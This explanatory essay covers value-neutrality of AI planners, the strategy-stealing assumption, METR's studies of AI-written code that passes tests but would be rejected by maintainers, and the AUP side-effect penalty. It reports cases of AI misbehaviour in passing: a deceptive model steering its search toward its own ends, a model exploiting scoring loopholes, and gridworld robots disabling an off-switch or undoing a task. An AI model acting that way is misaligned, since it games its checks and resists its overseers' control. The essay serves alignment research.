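# Value neutrality of planning components: what it means and how it might be verified in AI systems

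## What a planner is and what it would mean for it to be neutral

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. A chess program plans when it plays out lines of moves before committing to one, and a navigation app plans when it compares routes. The planner is the part of a system that does this. It takes an objective, meaning whatever the system has to achieve, and returns behaviour that serves it. A planner is value-neutral if it adds no preferences of its own, so that the intended results and side effects of the behaviour depend only on the objective it was given.

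A neutral navigation app should find the way to the hospital as readily as the way to the beach, and an engineer can check that it does by reading the code. Modern AI systems are harder to check because training shapes most of what goes on inside them, and nobody can identify which parts represent the goal and which parts pursue it. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that such systems might be easier to verify if one could show that their planners were neutral. Since then, people have used "neutral" in several senses, and a planner can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

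### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor with three marks on the floor ahead of it, 2, 4 and 8 steps away. At each moment it can step forward, step back or stay where it is. Three owners each want it at a different mark, which makes three objectives. Researchers usually write an objective as a reward function or utility function, a rule that assigns numbers to what happens. Here each objective gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot reaches the owner's mark and 0 for everything else. Textbook exercises often use similar rewards. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses a maze of 47 squares that gives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 elsewhere.

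A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. "Step forward until you stand on the second mark, then stay" is a policy. So is "always stay", which researchers call the no-op and use as a baseline. In the corridor, the no-op scores 0 on all three objectives.

A discount factor sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. At 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after two steps is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the start. After four steps it is worth about 0.66, and after eight about 0.43. The value of a policy is its expected total reward after discounting, and it depends on the objective. For example, walking to the 2-step mark and stopping there is worth 0.81 to the owner of that mark and nothing to the other two. V_y(π) denotes the value of policy π under objective y.

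To find a good policy without trying everything out in the real corridor, the robot needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. Their model predicts the next reward along with the next state, so it includes the objective. We can't ask whether a planner is neutral until we separate the objective from the world model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separated them in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, though their purpose was to study how far one can infer what people want from what they do. Their world model is an environment without rewards, and their planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

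Hubinger's notation expresses the same idea:

f: Y → (X → A)

Y is the set of objectives, X the set of situations and A the set of actions. The planner f returns a policy f(y) for each objective y. For the robot, Y has three members. If y is the objective for the farthest mark, f(y) might be "walk forward eight steps, then stay".

This definition doesn't require a planner to be competent, or even to pursue the objective it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted the planner to capture a person's biases as well as their reasoning. Their examples include a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest reward on the next step, and an indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever objective it receives. They also define the negative of a planner, which does for each objective what the original would do for the opposite objective.

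One planner for the corridor searches walks of any length and finds the way to all three marks. Another searches only 4 steps ahead and returns "stay" if it finds no reward within that distance. Both planners send the robot straight to the marks at 2 and 4 steps. For the mark at 8 steps, the limited planner returns "stay", so the owner of that mark gets nothing, although the robot could have walked there. Engineers often cap search depth to save computation, and whoever set this cap at 4 may have had no opinion about the far end of the corridor.

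### Splitting a model into procedure and objective

Hubinger's interest in planners came from a worry about trained systems. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model scores well by some training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the trained model may itself search through possible plans for those that score well by an internal objective. No programmer writes that internal objective. Training selects for whatever does well on the training examples, and more than one internal objective may fit them.

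Their illustration is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training scores will be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that seeks red things will competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Inner alignment is the match between the objective a trained model pursues and the one its makers trained it on. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger asks how a training procedure can guarantee that the model it produces will be trying to accomplish the training objective.

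In the blue-door maze, the agent has kept its skill but lost its goal. This suggests that skill and goal could be separate parts, which one might then check separately. Hubinger suggested this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 essay. The essay asks how an overseer could become confident that a model will never behave unacceptably, even in situations nobody can test beforehand. One of its examples is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody had yet factored that number, so no tester could produce the input. Hubinger concludes that the overseer must be able to see inside the model to a significant degree.

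He sketches two ways this might work. The relevant one starts from the conjecture that the most competitive models will run a highly coherent optimization process. If so, it should be possible to separate a model into a world model, an optimization procedure (a planner, in the terms above) and an objective. Designers would give the model a compartment for each part and use inspection tools to confirm that each part sat entirely within its own compartment. Training would reward the model for being easy to inspect. The overseer would then have to verify that the objective was the right one, but would only have to verify that the world model and the optimization procedure were value-neutral.

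Neutrality is attractive because it looks much easier to prove than goodness. Proving that every plan a powerful planner might produce is good would require an account of what is good, while proving that the planner favors no side would seem to require only a list of the sides.

Hubinger says in the same essay that checking the objective alone would not be enough, because a model's search process might not be aligned even if its objective is. He suggests that a deceptive model could run its search in a way that tends to find policies aligned with its own ends. The corridor example shows a similar problem without deception. When the limited planner is given the objective for the farthest mark, the robot does not move, even if we have confirmed that this objective is exactly what the owner wants.

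Later that year, in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger reduced the scheme to two parts, a value-neutral optimization procedure and a value-laden objective, and proposed a formula for scoring how neutral the procedure is. One commenter on the post did not expect optimization and objectives to separate cleanly.

### Three things that "neutral" can mean

In that post Hubinger calls a procedure value-neutral, relative to some set of objectives, if it does not tend to advantage any of them over the others. Towards the end, he also treats an action as non-neutral to the extent that it changes which values control which resources in the world. He acknowledged in the comments that he had been "sort of waffling" between two notions. The first concerns whether some values would do better than others if people copied a single AI many times and set the copies to work for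 many different values. The second concerns how resources end up distributed among all the agents actually present in the world. He expected the two to match in practice if most early advanced systems turn out much alike, but he granted that they are conceptually quite distinct. The plan to give each part of a model its own compartment adds the idea that the planner should contain no hidden objective.

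It helps to give the three ideas separate names:

- Equal service: the planner serves every objective in the set equally well.
- No added aims: the planner pursues nothing besides the objective it receives.
- Unchanged balance: the planner's actions leave the balance of control among the different values in the world as it was.

Hubinger's formula measures equal service.

The limited planner in the corridor has no added aims but fails at equal service. Nothing in it favours near marks as such, but its search is capped, so the owner of the farthest mark gets nothing from it. Hubinger describes the same combination on a larger scale in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, a follow-up post from 2020. He imagines an AI that tries to do whatever its owner tells it but is much better at achieving the owner's easy-to-measure values than the others. He attributes this imbalance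 to current training procedures generally.

Whether a planner serves all objectives equally depends on which objectives are in the set and on the environment. Without the farthest mark, the limited planner and the unlimited one would be indistinguishable. Similarly, a cap of 4 steps does no harm in a corridor 4 steps long. The commenter who doubted the clean split also wondered whether neutral optimization is a sensible concept apart from the agent's environment, and the corridor example lends some support to that doubt.

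A planner can also serve every objective equally and still plan badly. Suppose the greedy planner, like the limited one, leaves the robot standing when it finds no reward. It looks only one step ahead, so the robot stays put for all three objectives, and all three owners are equally badly off. If it looked 4 steps ahead, two owners would be better off and the third no worse off, but the planner would no longer serve them equally. Even a useless planner that returns the no-op for every objective meets all three definitions of neutrality.

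A planner can also serve everyone equally while pursuing an aim that none of them gave it. Suppose a power socket is one step behind the robot's starting point, and a planner that searches without limit always sends the robot to touch the socket first. The detour adds two steps, so every objective loses the same 19 per cent of its value. The equal loss would be little reassurance if touching the socket did something of consequence, such as extending the robot's control over the building's power supply. An indifferent planner could park the robot at the socket for good, which would leave all three owners with exactly what the no-op would have given them. Results do not always reveal that a planner is pursuing its own aim. If an indifferent planner always sends the robot to the farthest mark, and the route crosses the other two, each owner gets full value even though the planner ignored the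 request.

A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post described a maze in which a planner serves all objectives equally, adds nothing of its own, and still upsets the balance between them. Half of the possible destinations lie beyond a one-way door on the left and half beyond a one-way door on the right, all equally far away. A planner that searches without limit will reach any destination as well as any other, and it will do nothing else. But once the robot has gone through either door, half of the destinations are permanently out of reach. The commenter observed that every policy that goes anywhere is highly polarizing. This is mostly due to the maze rather than the planner, because the doors were already there and any errand would have meant choosing one. The planner can serve objectives equally and still change the balance because equal service compares what different objectives would get if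 each had the planner in turn, while balance depends on what happens to the rest when one of them actually has it.

A planner could protect the balance by rejecting any plan that makes another objective unachievable. In the maze with the one-way doors, the robot would then never leave the entrance. But the owner asked for a destination and said nothing about keeping the others reachable, so the planner has added a preference of its own. When a task has lasting side effects, a planner can guarantee an unchanged balance only by adding such an aim, unless the owner includes the restraint in the objective.

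## Why it matters whether a planner serves some goals better than others

In the corridor, one owner misses a visit to the far mark because the planner has a 4-step cap. Much more is at stake when AI systems earn money, run organisations and negotiate for people who want different things. People whose goal gets better help gain resources, which they can spend on still more help. Hubinger's interest in this problem grew out of work by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who had asked how much of the future people could keep if some AI systems were working against them.

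### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts from a hypothetical world in which unaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals that people do not share, control 1 per cent of all resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor had argued that people should then expect to end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems can, there are 100 evenly matched contestants, and by symmetry each should expect 1 per cent of the influence.

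The argument depends on whether the groups can keep up. Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures about as much influence. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that the other player could have used, which doesn't require spying on that player and copying its moves. Christiano imagines that an aligned AI, one that tries to do what its users want, would run whatever procedure the unaligned AI ran to find its strategy. In the notation of the corridor, both sides have an equally good planner f and give it different objectives y.

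Christiano finds this plausible mainly because most strategies for gaining influence involve gathering resources, which are useful for nearly anything. If an unaligned AI has found a good way to make money, an aligned AI can do the same and use the profits for its own goals. Some strategies are harder to copy. An agent might favour partners who share its values, which works only if such partners are common enough, so a majority can copy this from a minority but not the reverse. A parliament might also have obscure rules that help one set of values in a way nobody else can exploit. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to the truth to reason from, provided one then looks hard at the ways it could fail.

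The influence people capture also has to be flexible, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run and will have to decide later. Unlike an AI with a fixed goal such as making paperclips, their AI has to plan for whatever they turn out to want. In comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai doubted that an AI guided by its users' short-term wishes could plan as well as one with a definite long-term goal. Christiano answered that even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. Dai was not persuaded, and compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. Such a player may know that the program is taking up better positions but be unable to respond, except by handing every move to another program that plays to win.

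Dai also objected to the word "assumption", saying that people were using it for something they hoped to make true, which is closer to a research goal. Christiano agreed that the research goal could use a better name. Value-neutrality is part of that goal because if developers could show that a planner serves all objectives equally well, they would remove one reason the assumption might be false.

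### Goals that are easier to pursue

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some have little to do with planners. For instance, an agent that doesn't mind destroying the world can make threats that others can't match, and each generation's values may drift away from those of the one before. Other items describe goals that have an advantage because they are easier to pursue.

He considers a failure of AI alignment the most important of these. Suppose people learn to build very capable AI systems, but every one ends up pursuing paperclips. Building one would be an excellent strategy for anybody who wants paperclips and useless to everybody else. This is the most extreme form of unequal service, in which the only available planner serves a single member of Y.

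Institutions could create a milder version of the same problem. If large groups of people are much more effective when they chase short-term metrics, a society might end up optimizing for them whether or not its members care about them. Christiano worries less about this than about AI because he thinks companies and bureaucracies are still weak compared with the people in them. Persuasion could also favour some goals over others, since it may be easier to win people over to a simple slogan, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, than to subtle values. Actors whose values are easy to state formally may also find it easier to agree on an explicit compromise, while people who want to keep their options open have to set up a way to govern their shared resources.

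The objective "do what this person wants" is simple to state only while the person is there to ask. An AI with this objective has to keep the person alive and protect them from manipulation, which an AI whose objective is to make paperclips doesn't have to do.

In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden grouped several of these failures together as cases in which some goals make it intrinsically easier to gather flexible influence. He wrote that it is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and easier to coordinate around goals that are simple. On this account, the assumption would break down even without any AI rebelling if developers were good at building planners for checkable goals and mediocre at building them for the rest.

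### A contest among many agents, or a property of one AI

Wei Dai pointed out the two notions of strategy-stealing that Hubinger was "waffling" between. Christiano's essay is about competition among all the agents in the world, while Hubinger mostly had in mind a single AI that people copy and use to pursue different values.

Whether each planner passes the test for a single AI doesn't settle whether the contest between owners is balanced. Suppose the three owners in the corridor each buy a specialised robot that can reach only its owner's mark. Each planner fails the test because it is useless to the other two owners, yet the contest is balanced. Now suppose that only two of the owners can afford a robot, and both buy the planner that searches without limit. That planner passes the test because it can reach any of the three marks, but the third owner gets nothing.

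Hubinger's view implies that specialised robots would be rare, because copying an existing system is easier than designing a new one. A bias in the common design would then appear in nearly every system. In his 2020 follow-up post, he says the single-AI sense is more meaningful if one system, or many nearly identical ones, does most of the work. There may then be no rival AI to keep up with, but people would still want the AI they had to serve different goals.

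According to Dai's notes on *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger had moved some way from the original idea of preserving the distribution of resources towards preserving the distribution of value, meaning how well each goal is doing by its own standards. The two can differ, since two goals might each keep half of the world's resources while a planner used one half very well and wasted the other. Dai also wrote that a lack of neutrality doesn't clearly match any of Christiano's eleven failures. Failed alignment comes closest, but one could argue that an AI can be aligned and still not be value-neutral.

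### An obedient AI that is better at making money

In Hubinger's 2020 post, the owner of the obedient but lopsided AI is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. He wants Google to make money, and presumably he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a generally good state. But the AI is much better at making money for Google than at putting the world in a good state.

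Pichai might then give the AI a lot of power to make money, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise it but have little choice, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. In both cases, the AI obeys him. For such cases, Hubinger suggests that Y should contain all the values people might actually want an AI to pursue, and he proposes using optimization power, in bits, to measure how well the AI serves each of them.

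A short calculation shows how such a difference could build up. Suppose an owner divides some resources equally between two goals, profit and the state of the world, and has the same AI manage both halves. The profit half grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half by 5 per cent. I have made these rates up for illustration, and nothing depends on their exact size. After t years, the slower goal's share of the total is

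1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.05)^t)

| Years | Profit, as a multiple of its start | State of the world, as a multiple of its start | Slower goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 50 | 117 | 11.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 131.5 | 1% |

The slower goal's resources never shrink, and after 50 years they are more than eleven times what they were at the start. If the two goals draw on separate supplies, supporters of the slower goal may have little to complain about. Its falling share matters when both goals need the same land, computing power or political influence, because the side with 91 per cent of the resources can outbid the side with 9 per cent.

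The result also depends on the AI making the profit half grow at a faster rate. If the AI instead doubled the profit half once, and both halves then grew at the same rate, the other goal's share would drop to a third of the total and stay there. Christiano draws a similar distinction when discussing people who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. He thinks this difference may give the AI a one-time advantage but doesn't expect it to change the basic dynamics.

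In the table, the two halves stay separate, but a real owner could move money between them. If the owner pooled everything at the end of each year and divided it equally again, the total would grow by 7.5 per cent a year. After 50 years the slower goal would have 37 times its original resources instead of 11.5. If the owner instead put everything into profit for 50 years and then spent half of the proceeds on the state of the world, the slower goal would have 117 times its original resources. This is an example of strategy-stealing, in which the supporters of the difficult goal make money the way everyone else does and decide later what to buy with it.

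For the Google example to work, the AI must be unusually good at making money, and something must also stop that money from serving the other goals. Making the money might do damage that later spending can't repair, or the other goals might need action before the money is available. The AI might also be as bad at improving the world by spending money as it was at improving it directly. Competition, which Hubinger mentions, could have the same effect. If rival companies reinvest everything they earn, Google can't divert half of its profits for long without falling behind.

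### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who summarised *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* for a newsletter, said he was still confused about the purpose of the strategy-stealing assumption. He argued that if people can build unaligned AI but not aligned AI, the assumption has already failed. If they can build aligned AI, they presumably won't deploy the unaligned kind, so there is no opponent whose strategies need stealing. He allowed for exceptions, since somebody might deploy an unaligned AI by mistake, or a malicious group might build an AI aligned with the group. The assumption would be reassuring in those cases, as long as those responsible started with few resources. But Shah didn't think they were the main scenario to worry about, and he considered it much more relevant whether people could align AI at all.

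Hubinger replied that he had in mind a property of a single AI, not this scenario. He also thought that Shah's division into "aligned" and "unaligned" left out a lot. He expected people to build systems that try to do what their users want but can't necessarily work out what that is. Such a system could be much better at serving some of its users' values than others, and it would then move resources away from the mix that people really want. He compared the outcome to "going out with a whimper", Christiano's scenario in which easy-to-specify values gradually win out over the rest. He added that verifying neutrality might help separate a model's optimization process from its objective, which is a reason to do it that has nothing to do with competition.

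The reply deals with Shah's complaint about the missing opponent, since the Google example involves only one AI and one owner with several values. But Shah also asked why we shouldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has figured out the others, and that question applies directly to the Google example.

An obedient AI would follow such an instruction, and its planner would not need to change, because the restraint would be part of the objective. But the owner would lose profits, and in Hubinger's example Google's competitors might not wait. The AI would also have to recognise which goals it understood badly. If it mistook a rise in survey scores for a rise in happiness, it would have no reason to hold back. Shah's suggestion therefore works best when the owner isn't under pressure and the AI can tell which goals it understands badly. In that case, unequal service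 seems a manageable nuisance.

### Losing with equal tools

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values might lose even if every goal had an equally good planner. He distinguished two kinds of handicap. One is the difficulty of pointing an AI at goodness, perhaps because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. The other comes from the content of the values and would remain even if engineers removed the first.

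Carlsmith starts with a case in which the content of the goals makes no difference. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, competes with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Neither has an inherent advantage, because they gather resources by the same methods and differ only in what they finally make. Carlsmith then imagines agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer would refuse to do that, because each wants the galaxy for something. Two parties in a wasteful race can often agree to slow down because both would gain, but they can't make that agreement with a locust, because it likes the waste.

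Carlsmith also gives more everyday examples. An honest agent rules out strategies that involve lying or stealing. A compassionate agent may reject the most effective strategy because it involves suffering. Agents that care about people must protect fragile human bodies, and agents that stop to reflect may fall behind those that don't.

Christiano's list ends with a related point, that people care about many things besides the long-run future. If they spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent on influencing it, while the unaligned AI spends all of its 1 per cent, the AI accounts for 1 part in 10.9 of the total spent and could end up with around 9 per cent of the influence.

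A neutral planner can't remove handicaps like these. Suppose the owner of the farthest mark in the corridor asks the robot to pause after every step and check the floor for insects. The trip then takes 16 moments instead of 8, and its discounted value falls from 0.43 to about 0.19. The unlimited planner serves this owner as well as any planner could, but it can't shorten the trip.

It is hard to tell how much weight the locusts deserve. Much depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have it, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, and he finds the amount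 of control this might take frightening. The milder cases don't depend on any of this, since scruples and divided attention already put people at a disadvantage.

### Why training might favour goals that are easy to measure

Hubinger blames current training methods for the imbalance in his Google example, but gives no evidence that they favour goals that are easy to measure. However, the way developers use reinforcement learning could plausibly produce that bias.

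In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training may require millions of these scores. For some tasks a computer can supply them, for example by running a program against a set of tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with an answer key. These scores arrive immediately, cost almost nothing and are the same every time. Nobody can score a plan for improving the world in this way. Human judges could assess it, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree, and the plan's real effects might take decades to appear. With a fixed budget, a developer can therefore give a model far more practice on tasks that a computer can score.

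Many tasks also have one aspect that is easy to measure and another that isn't. Suppose a model writes two programs that pass the same tests, one clear and the other too tangled to maintain. A reward based on the tests is the same for both, so training doesn't favor the clear one. If tangled programs are easier to produce, or pass the tests slightly more often, training will favor them.

This would make the training procedure a biased planner. Developers start with an objective, find a reward that stands in for it, train a model on that reward and deploy the model. The result can be excellent when the reward matches the objective but poor when the reward captures only part of it. In a comment on *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger warned that a procedure of the form "train an RL agent and then use that" might favour simple proxies over what people really want.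 But in the same comment he said he didn't think the tendency of optimization procedures to work better for some values than for others was "that bad".

### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a convenient place to look for the effect because people can judge the same code by an easy standard and a harder one. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, usually have automatic tests. They also have maintainers, experienced developers who decide whether to merge proposed changes into the project. Maintainers want the code to work, but also to be readable and to fit in with the code around it.

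METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then examined 15 of its contributions by hand and reported that none was fit to merge as it stood. The agent had often got the core of the code right, but there were problems with its formatting, its general quality and the tests that should have accompanied it.

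METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a later, larger study of pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, by AI agents. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 of the agents' contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

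Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them judge changes written by people and used the results to correct for inconsistency. The proportion was still about half after this correction. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the share of contributions that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic score. Maintainers rejected some contributions for poor code quality, some for breaking unrelated parts of the project, and others for failing to do the main thing the task required.

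These results fit Hubinger's premise, but neither study tests it directly. Equal service concerns how a planner performs when given different objectives, whereas METR judged a single set of contributions by two standards. A direct test would have an agent write code to pass the tests on one run and code that the maintainers would accept on another. The agents might do much better by the maintainers' standard if that were their objective. They might also improve if they could revise their work. METR notes that the agents in the 2026 study had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would, so it doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on their abilities. The newest of those agents dates from the second half of 2025, so the study doesn't measure the gap for the systems of late 2026.

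The tests behind the automatic scores can also be too strict, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an analysis of coding benchmarks. Developers usually write a test to confirm one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that solves the problem equally well. A count of how many passing contributions the maintainers would reject leaves out any good code that fails the tests.

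The compounding calculation depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. The measurable goal has the kind of advantage shown in the table if maintainers' opinions of AI-written code rise more slowly than benchmark scores, but only a head start if both rise at the same rate. According to daily.dev's summary, METR found some sign of slower improvement, but this is one of the study's weaker findings.

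### Making hard goals easier to score

Developers can score a planner's attempts without tests or answer keys. They can collect human judgements and train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict them. Or experts can write a list of criteria, known as a rubric, and a language model can grade each attempt against it. Either method scores every attempt at a small fraction of the cost of a human judge, which weakens the argument that planners can't be trained on goals that are hard to measure.

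METR posted a copy of the 2025 study to the forum LessWrong under the title *METR Research Update*. A commenter there claimed that larger reward models seem to have "cracked" the problem for tasks that are hard to verify, citing AI solutions by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which competitors write full proofs. The commenter considered OpenAI's solutions correct but less polished than DeepMind's, and guessed that the two companies had used about the same amount of computation and effort. If so, producing polished proofs may take little more of either than producing correct ones. But the guess was about private training runs, and people agree far less about what makes a good world than mathematicians do about what makes a good proof.

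Some commenters also questioned METR's choice of model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users meant and exploiting loopholes in scoring when it wrote code, so another model might have done better. The 2026 study partly answers this, because it covered agents from a period of more than a year and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing code.

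Rubrics and reward models can also make a planner less neutral. They replace a hard-to-measure goal with a measurable one, and the model learns to score well on that measure. If the measure captures some kinds of success better than others, the trained model is likely to end up with the same bias. This may not matter much for code, since a good maintainer can usually tell good code from bad and a reward model can learn from many such decisions. It is more of a problem for Pichai's wish that the world be in a good state, because nobody could assemble a large collection of plans for the world with reliable verdicts on how each one turned out.

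### Difficulty and bias

An AI may also serve one goal better than another because that goal is easier to achieve, regardless of how the AI was trained. Writing code that a maintainer will accept is usually harder than writing code that only has to pass tests, for human programmers as well as for AI. Even without AI, Pichai would find it easier to make money for Google than to put the world in a good state.

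In the corridor, we can separate difficulty from bias exactly. With the unlimited planner, the owner of the nearest mark gets 0.81 and the owner of the farthest gets 0.43. This difference of 0.38 is due entirely to distance, and no planner could reduce it without making the nearest owner worse off. With the limited planner, the farthest owner gets nothing, so the difference grows to 0.81. Distance still accounts for 0.38 of this, and the cap on the search accounts for the other 0.43.

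We can divide the gap like this only because we know the best result any planner could achieve for each mark. Nobody knows the best possible result for improving the world, or even for fixing a fault in scikit-learn. Researchers could try using experts' performance as a substitute. They might choose pairs of tasks that take experts equally long, where a computer can check the result of only one. If AI agents did much better on the checkable tasks, difficulty would be a less likely explanation and training a more likely one.

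If an AI serves one of its owner's goals worse than another, knowing the cause would help the owner decide what to do. If Pichai's AI were bad at improving the world because its developers had trained it on the wrong rewards, he could ask them for a better AI. If the cause were that improving the world is harder than making money, a better planner would only partly close the gap, and he would have to give the harder goal a larger share of his resources.

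## The neutrality score and the impact measure it comes from

Hubinger adapted his formula for scoring a planner from attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for stopping an AI from doing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. AUP measures how one action affects many objectives, while Hubinger's score measures how much a planner achieves for each objective when it works for that objective. The two formulas take different inputs, and a planner can score perfectly on one and badly on the other, although they look so alike that Hubinger described them as two statistics of the same distribution.

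### Penalising side effects without listing them

A side effect is an impact on the world that an agent didn't need to have to achieve its objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna gave the standard example of a robot that has to cross a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need a penalty for each of the other objects in the room.

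Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one general penalty instead. They imagine a factory robot whose reward is slightly wrong. Its designers can correct the reward once they see the robot misbehave, but this doesn't help if the robot has already wrecked the equipment it needs for the right task. Such accidents usually interfere with many objectives at once. A broken machine, for example, interferes with making every product it could have made. So a robot that stays able to achieve a wide range of objectives will probably stay able to achieve the right one, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

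To calculate the penalty, the designers first choose a set of auxiliary objectives, which doesn't have to include the right one. For each auxiliary objective y, the robot estimates Q_y(x, a), the value it could get under y if it took action a in situation x and then did its best for y from then on. This is the attainable utility of y after that action. The robot makes the same estimate for the no-op, takes the size of the difference, and adds up the differences over all the auxiliary objectives. In Hubinger's notation, the penalty is

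impact(x, a, Y) = (1/C) Σ_y |Q_y(x, a) − Q_y(x, no-op)|

C is a scaling constant, which Turner and colleagues set in their experiments to the sum of the attainable utilities after the no-op. The robot maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight the designers choose.

Suppose the robot in the corridor is at its starting point and the three marks are the auxiliary objectives. If it waits for one moment (the no-op), it can reach the marks in 3, 5 and 9 moments, counting the wait, so the attainable utilities are 0.729, 0.590 and 0.387. If it steps forward, they are 0.810, 0.656 and 0.430. The differences add up to 0.19 and the no-op values to 1.71, and dividing the first sum by the second gives a penalty of 0.11. A step back, which the robot can easily undo, has a similar penalty (0.10). If the robot fell into a hole and couldn't climb out, all three attainable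 utilities would drop to zero and the penalty would be 1.

The formula penalizes the step forward even though the step brings the robot closer to all three marks, because the vertical bars turn both gains and losses into positive numbers. One of Turner and colleagues' experiments illustrates why they included the bars.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few dozen squares. In each of the five tasks, a robot could earn its reward in a way that had an undesirable side effect:

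- Crate: the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck for good.
- Person: the shortest path runs into somebody who is pacing up and down.
- Off-switch: the robot will shut down before it reaches the goal unless it disables its off-switch. The best outcome is to accept the shutdown.
- Vase: the robot earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
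- Pallet: a pallet is on its way to a person, and the robot should not block it.

They compared AUP with several altered versions, a robot with no penalty, and relative reachability, an earlier measure by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises a robot for making situations harder to reach.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
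| AUP without looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting situation | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

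The failures explain most of AUP's design. A robot that disables its off-switch can achieve things it couldn't achieve while switched off, so a penalty that covers only losses doesn't penalise disabling the switch. With the vertical bars, the penalty counts the abilities the robot gains as well as those it loses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a later method that also compares each action with doing nothing but penalises only negative effects, much like the version that failed here.

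The choice of baseline also affects the robot's behavior. Comparing the present with the starting situation penalizes the robot for every change in the world, including those it didn't cause, so it blocked the pallet to keep things as they were. Comparing the present with a world in which the robot never acted penalizes it for as long as the vase is intact, because in that world the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. The robot therefore collected the reward for rescuing the vase, then put it back on the belt to break. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

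Looking ahead was necessary because disabling the off-switch may make little difference within a single step. If the robot could still disable it a moment later, waiting leaves its options almost unchanged. The version that passed predicted nine steps ahead, once after acting and once after waiting, and compared the results.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary objectives at random, so they had little to do with the tasks. Surprisingly, as few as five were enough to avoid side effects, which they took as evidence that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. The method did depend on the weight λ. When λ was above 1, the robot never ended a task by reaching the goal, because finishing would have removed its ability to do anything else, and the penalty for that was greater than the reward.

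### Larger worlds and language models

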